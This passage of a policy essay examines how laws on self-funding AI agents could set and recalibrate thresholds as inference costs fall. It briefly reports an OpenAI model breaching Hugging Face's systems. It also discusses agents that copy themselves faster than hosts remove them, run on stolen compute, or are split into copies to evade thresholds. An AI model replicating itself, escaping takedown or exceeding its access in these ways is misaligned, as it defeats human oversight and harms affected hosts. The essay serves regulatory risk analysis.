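Suppose a law applies to any agent that earns more than $900 a month, which is what it costs to run the second section's example agent at $24 a day for inference and $6 for everything else. If inference gets ten times cheaper in a year, the same agent needs only $252 a month to cover its costs. If it earns $500, it supports itself comfortably, but the law doesn't apply to it. If inference gets only 40% cheaper, the agent needs $612, so the law still misses it if it earns between $612 and $900.

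As inference costs fall, a fixed revenue threshold would miss more and more of the agents that can run without a sponsor. The $10,000 cash-reporting rule drifted the other way, covering ever smaller payments in real terms as prices rose. If competition also lowers pay for agents' work, some agents will drop below $900 while doing the same work and covering their costs as easily as before. The total number above $900 could still grow, because cheaper inference lets people run more agents.

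Agents that can't support themselves could also meet a fixed revenue threshold. The San Francisco shop run by Claude seems to have taken in about $6,000 a month while losing money. It would meet the threshold every month, although it would probably close if Andon Labs stopped funding it.

An operator could stay under the threshold by splitting an agent that earns $1,200 a month into two that earn $600 each, for the price of a second server. California's revenue test combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, and a law on agents could likewise add up the income of all copies with one owner. That would fail if each copy had its own wallet and kept everything it earned, an arrangement Qu and colleagues describe. Officials would then have to trace the copies to a common source without an owner's accounts.

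### Revenue that covers running cost

A law could instead adopt Qu and colleagues' break-even condition and apply to any agent whose revenue at least equals its running cost. This threshold would not need updating, because revenue and cost are both measured in current prices.

As costs fall, agents that nobody worries about will meet the self-funding threshold. For example, the busiest agent in the build or die snapshot would meet it with its 32 cents of sales if its costs were 22 times lower.

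Suppose ten of 1,000 agents could do serious harm, and all ten cover their costs. While inference is expensive, 20 harmless agents also cover theirs, so a third of the agents under the law are dangerous. If inference becomes cheap enough for 490 harmless agents to cover their costs, the dangerous share falls to one in fifty. The law still applies to all ten dangerous agents, but an inspector has to look through 500 to find them.

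Requiring a larger margin wouldn't fix this. A bot that costs 5 cents a day and earns $1 brings in twenty times its cost, while an agent that costs $24 and earns $26 brings in 8% more than its cost. A law requiring revenue of twice the running cost would exclude the agent and keep the bot. A minimum surplus in dollars would exclude the bot, but it would bring back a fixed dollar amount.

The number of agents under the law could also shrink, if competition cut their pay as fast as inference got cheaper.

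### A test of earning ability

Regulators could also test a model before release and apply the law if it can earn its running cost in an evaluation, so they would not have to wait until an agent had made money. But the result would depend on prices as well as on the model.

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 jobs worth $200 each, and it completes ten. It earns $2,000 but spends $3,000 on inference, at $30 per attempt, so it fails the self-funding test. A year later inference costs a tenth as much, so the same model, with unchanged abilities, spends $300 and passes. If competition has meanwhile cut the pay for each job to $20, it earns $200 and fails again.

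If evaluators used the same prices every year, the result would be stable, but after two or three years the test would no longer show whether the model can support itself.

A developer may also have no reason to repeat the test when inference prices fall. In 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models every time their effective compute (a measure that combines computing power, data and better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Under its 2026 framework, Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Lower inference prices don't change a model's capabilities or performance, so it could become able to support itself without triggering a new test. If its weights are public, the developer couldn't withdraw it even after a new test.

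One solution is to run the test with inference priced below today's rate. Google designed its 2024 evaluations so that a model would pass them some time before it reached a dangerous level of capability. A regulator could do the same by charging the model a tenth of the current price for inference and the full price for everything else. This would give a year's warning if inference gets ten times cheaper a year, and about four and a half years if it gets 40% cheaper a year.

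### Enough left over for a copy

A law aimed at agents that copy themselves could apply once an agent's surplus can pay for a copy. Suppose an agent earns $26 a day and a copy costs $50. If its inference bill is $24 a day, its surplus is $2 a day and it needs 25 days to save for a copy. If the bill falls tenfold to $2.40, the surplus rises almost twelvefold to $23.60, and the agent needs about two days.

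The agent can also better withstand a drop in revenue. If revenue falls by 10%, the agent loses money at the higher bill, but at the lower one it can still afford a copy every two and a half days.

The threshold's wording must include a time period, because any agent with a surplus can eventually pay for a copy. An agent that saves 10 cents a day could buy a $50 copy after 500 days. Qu and colleagues consider an agent hard to remove if it starts copies faster than others take them down, which suggests how to choose the period. If hosts typically take ten days to find and remove an instance, an agent with the $24 daily bill saves only $20 in that time and is removed before it can afford a copy. With the $2.40 bill, it saves $236, enough for four copies. A ten-day period would exclude the first agent and include the second, a distinction that matters for public safety.

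This wording therefore tracks one kind of danger better than break-even does, but it can still miss agents that have money they didn't earn. Andreessen's $50,000 gift to Truth Terminal would have paid for a thousand $50 copies, so a law that counts only surplus from sales would overlook the richest agent on record. A law could instead count all the money an agent controls.

Shared money raises a similar problem. Qu and colleagues describe copies that pay into one wallet, which the developer can empty. Ten agents that each add $2 a day can fund a $50 copy every two and a half days, while one agent alone would need 25 days. In another arrangement, the agent passes part of its surplus to the developer once its balance exceeds a set amount. If the law treated those payments as a running cost, an agent could lower its reported surplus by paying the developer more.

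The table compares the four wordings.

| The law applies if the agent | Inference gets cheaper and pay stays the same | Pay falls as fast as the price of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Earns more than a fixed sum | It misses agents that now need less | It misses even more |
| Covers its running cost | It covers more agents, many of them trivial | It covers about as many, or fewer |
| Can earn its running cost in a test | A model that failed may pass | The same model probably still fails |
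| Can pay for a copy within a set period | It covers more agents, and they can multiply faster | It covers fewer, unless copies also get cheaper |

In the last case, the fall in revenue can outweigh everything else. If revenue and the bill both fall tenfold, to $2.60 and $2.40 a day, the agent saves 20 cents a day and needs 250 days to afford a $50 copy.

### Choosing an index

Lawmakers who prefer a fixed sum could link it to the price of inference. The table shows what a $100 threshold would become after two years at five published rates of price decline. The third column adjusts the whole sum with the price. The last column adjusts 80% of it and keeps the other 20% fixed, which matches the example agent's mix of costs.

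| Price of inference each year | Source | Whole sum follows the index | Only the inference share follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 7% | Zhu, same models over time | $87 | $90 |
| Falls 40% | Zhu, ability held constant | $36 | $49 |
| 5 times cheaper | Gundlach and colleagues, slower end | $4 | $23 |
| 10 times cheaper | Gundlach and colleagues, faster end | $1 | $21 |
| 13 times cheaper | Epoch AI | $0.59 | $20 |

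If the whole threshold follows the price index, the highest result is almost 150 times the lowest. If only the inference share follows it, the highest is a little over four times the lowest. Indexing only the inference share, and not server costs or fees, therefore removes most of the disagreement between results based on different price studies.

Ignoring the costs that don't fall with inference prices would lower the threshold far too much. A $900 monthly threshold that fell tenfold a year would be $90 after one year and $9 after two, while the example agent would still need $252 and then $187 a month to cover its costs. The law would then apply to many agents that depend on a sponsor.

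Using an official statistic doesn't settle the matter. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices for its consumer index by tracking the same products over time, without adjusting for quality. An official index of inference prices built that way would probably give a figure close to the $87 in the first row.

A better index would still leave a wide range of possible thresholds. Zhu's 95% interval for the 40% rate would put the threshold anywhere from $17 to $80 after two years. The paper's first version gave a rate of 0.73 a year in logs, which Zhu revised to 0.51 after correcting a spreadsheet. That revision would have raised the two-year threshold from $23 to $36, so an agent earning $30 would have gone from above it to below it.

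The right rate also depends on the agent. An agent that never changes models would see only the 7% fall, while one that sells the newest abilities might see no fall at all.

Zhu warns that a rate fitted to 19 months of data does not support a forecast, so writing any of these rates into a statute would be a mistake. A regulator could instead publish the cost of running a reference agent, much as statisticians price a basket of groceries. It would pick a set of real paid jobs, find the cheapest model that can do them, and set the threshold at the total cost of tokens, server time, tools and fees, including failed attempts.

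The regulator would have to collect its own data. Zhu recommends counting the tokens used per task every month, since a single count can't show how the cost of a task changes. The reference jobs would also go out of date. If customers stopped paying for one, the regulator would have to replace it, and the choice of replacement would move the threshold.

### Who changes the number, and when

A legislature that doesn't trust a formula can let officials adjust the threshold. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, developers would have to report training runs above 10^22 operations, about a week of computing on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The drafters chose a level that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and a technical body would follow trends in AI and adjust the limits. The drafters considered the hardware limits safe only for the algorithms of mid-2025, so they also proposed restricting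 research on better algorithms, which would slow the drift. A law on self-funding agents couldn't do the same, since few governments would want to stop inference from getting cheaper.

Regulators can act faster than legislatures, but they may still be too slow. Suppose a regulator needs six months to prepare a change and lawmakers then have three months to object, as they do under the EU's AI Act. If the price of inference falls tenfold a year, it falls more than fivefold in those nine months.

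The interval between scheduled reviews limits how far the threshold can drift. At the tenfold rate, inference prices fall 90% between annual reviews and about 44% between quarterly ones. If prices fell 40% a year, they would fall only about 12% a quarter, and quarterly reviews would be a waste of effort.

With a trigger, the regulator would not have to guess how fast costs will change. It would recalculate the threshold whenever the reference agent's cost had halved or doubled since the last change. If inference got ten times cheaper each year, the $30-a-day example would reach $15 after five months and $7.50 after fourteen. Servers, tools and fees would keep the cost above $6, so it would not halve again, and the threshold would probably stay at $7.50 unless those other costs changed too.

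Some triggers for recalibration are events rather than prices. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. A separate OpenAI model had by then breached Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI said the changes were not only a response to that. Waiting for an event gives officials a strong reason to act, but the old threshold stays in force until something goes wrong.

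A threshold can also weaken if reaching it can trigger a revision. Under its 2026 framework, Google sets alert levels below its main thresholds. If a model reaches an alert level, but Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the main threshold, its response may include updating the alert level. This is a sensible way to handle a false alarm, but if a law worked this way, the developer whose model reached the level would gain the most from raising it. A regulator could avoid this by setting the recalibration formula in advance and requiring an outside review before any increase.

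### Conditions that prices don't move

Lawmakers could also rely less on money by adding conditions that the price of inference doesn't affect.

The most useful criterion is probably the absence of a responsible operator, since a self-sustaining agent can outlast the person a court would hold liable. A law could apply to agents that cover their costs and have no registered person who can stop them and is liable for the damage they cause. Most small bots have an owner who could register in a few minutes, so the law would not restrict them however cheap inference became.

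People could get round this by naming an operator who has no money or can't be found. Qu and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to carry insurance or post a bond to cover any harm it does. They would also let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, while keeping the people who benefit from deploying it liable so that an owner couldn't use the agent to avoid liability. The size of the bond should depend on the harm an agent might do, so general inflation would be a reasonable index for it.

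Requiring a bond for every copy would also slow copying. If each $50 copy needed a $500 bond, the agent that saves $23.60 a day would wait 23 days to copy itself instead of two, nearly as long as it did when inference cost ten times as much. The bond would restrain the agent by raising its costs, without changing the threshold. It would work only if hosts refused to rent to agents that hadn't posted one. Qu and colleagues expect agents to spread across providers and countries, and some hosts would take the business anyway.

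The law might also set a condition on scale, applying only to agents that run on more than, say, twenty machines, or to copies that together handle more than a set amount of money. Machine counts don't drift with token prices the way dollar sums do, but they drift with efficiency. If a better model lets one processor run ten copies instead of one, the same agents need a tenth as many machines. Counting running copies would be better, although harder for outsiders to do.

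A direct test of whether an agent can install and restart itself on a new machine would separate agents that can multiply from those that can only make money. The result doesn't depend on the price of inference, although it will change as models improve.

Each extra condition also gives an agent another way to avoid regulation. If the law covers only agents that fund themselves, have no operator and can copy themselves, an agent that meets two of the three conditions is exempt. Lawmakers could instead use the conditions to sort agents by priority, and require little more than registration from those that meet only the financial one.

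### Arguments against recalibrating

Inference prices might stop falling, or even rise. Zhu's index was flat in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand for tokens is growing faster than supply. If lawmakers allowed only reductions, a price rise would leave the threshold too low, and the law would cover agents that need a sponsor again. Any formula should therefore be able to raise the threshold as well as lower it. The error from a price rise would probably be small at first. Once inference has fallen to $2.40 of the example agent's $8.40 daily cost, doubling the price of inference raises the monthly threshold from $252 to $324.

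Frequent changes would make it hard for people to know whether the law applies to them. With the halving trigger and the tenfold rate, the $900 threshold becomes $450 after five months, and the owner of an agent that earns $500 acquires new duties without having done anything. The FTC's merger thresholds change every year without much trouble, but only by a few per cent. Regulators could announce changes well ahead and bring them into force on one date a year. They could also keep an agent under the law for twelve months once it qualifies, so that it doesn't move in and out with every good or bad month. Because changes would take effect late, the threshold would always be somewhat too high while costs are falling.

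Costs are also easy to hide or misstate. An owner who wants to avoid the law can pad the agent's expenses, for example by having it buy services from a company the owner controls. Even an honest owner may not know which price to use. Zhu found three different prices for one model at launch: the developer's discounted launch price, the price a data service recorded, and resellers' prices.

A regulator could value everything at published market prices, so that free credits or a server the owner pays for would count as a subsidy. But an agent that runs on stolen computing power would then seem to be losing money, although it pays nothing and needs no sponsor. The law would have to treat donated computing as a cost and stolen computing as free, so somebody would have to find out where the computing came from. Hosts and inference suppliers are better placed than an agent's owner to report this,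 since they can see who pays and from which machines. Qu and colleagues propose watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, which doesn't require knowing the agent's profits.

The most serious argument against recalibrating is that the law may cover more agents because more agents have become dangerous. If a tenfold fall in inference prices lets many more agents run without a sponsor, then a break-even test that covers them is working as its drafters intended. Raising the threshold to keep the number of cases constant would then be a mistake, much like raising computer export limits because officials could no longer police so many machines.

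How much a lower break-even point adds to the risk depends on what else the agents can do. Cheaper inference helps an agent pay for computing power, but it does less to help the agent maintain copies or get past security measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that in 2023 evaluations, models could already navigate websites to get computing resources and set up basic servers to run a model. If agents already have the technical skills, money may be one of the last obstacles, and a lower break-even point means more risk. If they can't yet maintain copies or get past a host's defences, a bot that starts earning its 17 cents a day is no more dangerous than before.

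A regulator whose caseload suddenly grows should test whether a sample of the new agents can copy themselves before it changes the financial threshold. If most of them can't, it can add copying ability as a condition and leave the threshold alone. If most of them can, it needs more inspectors to handle the larger caseload.
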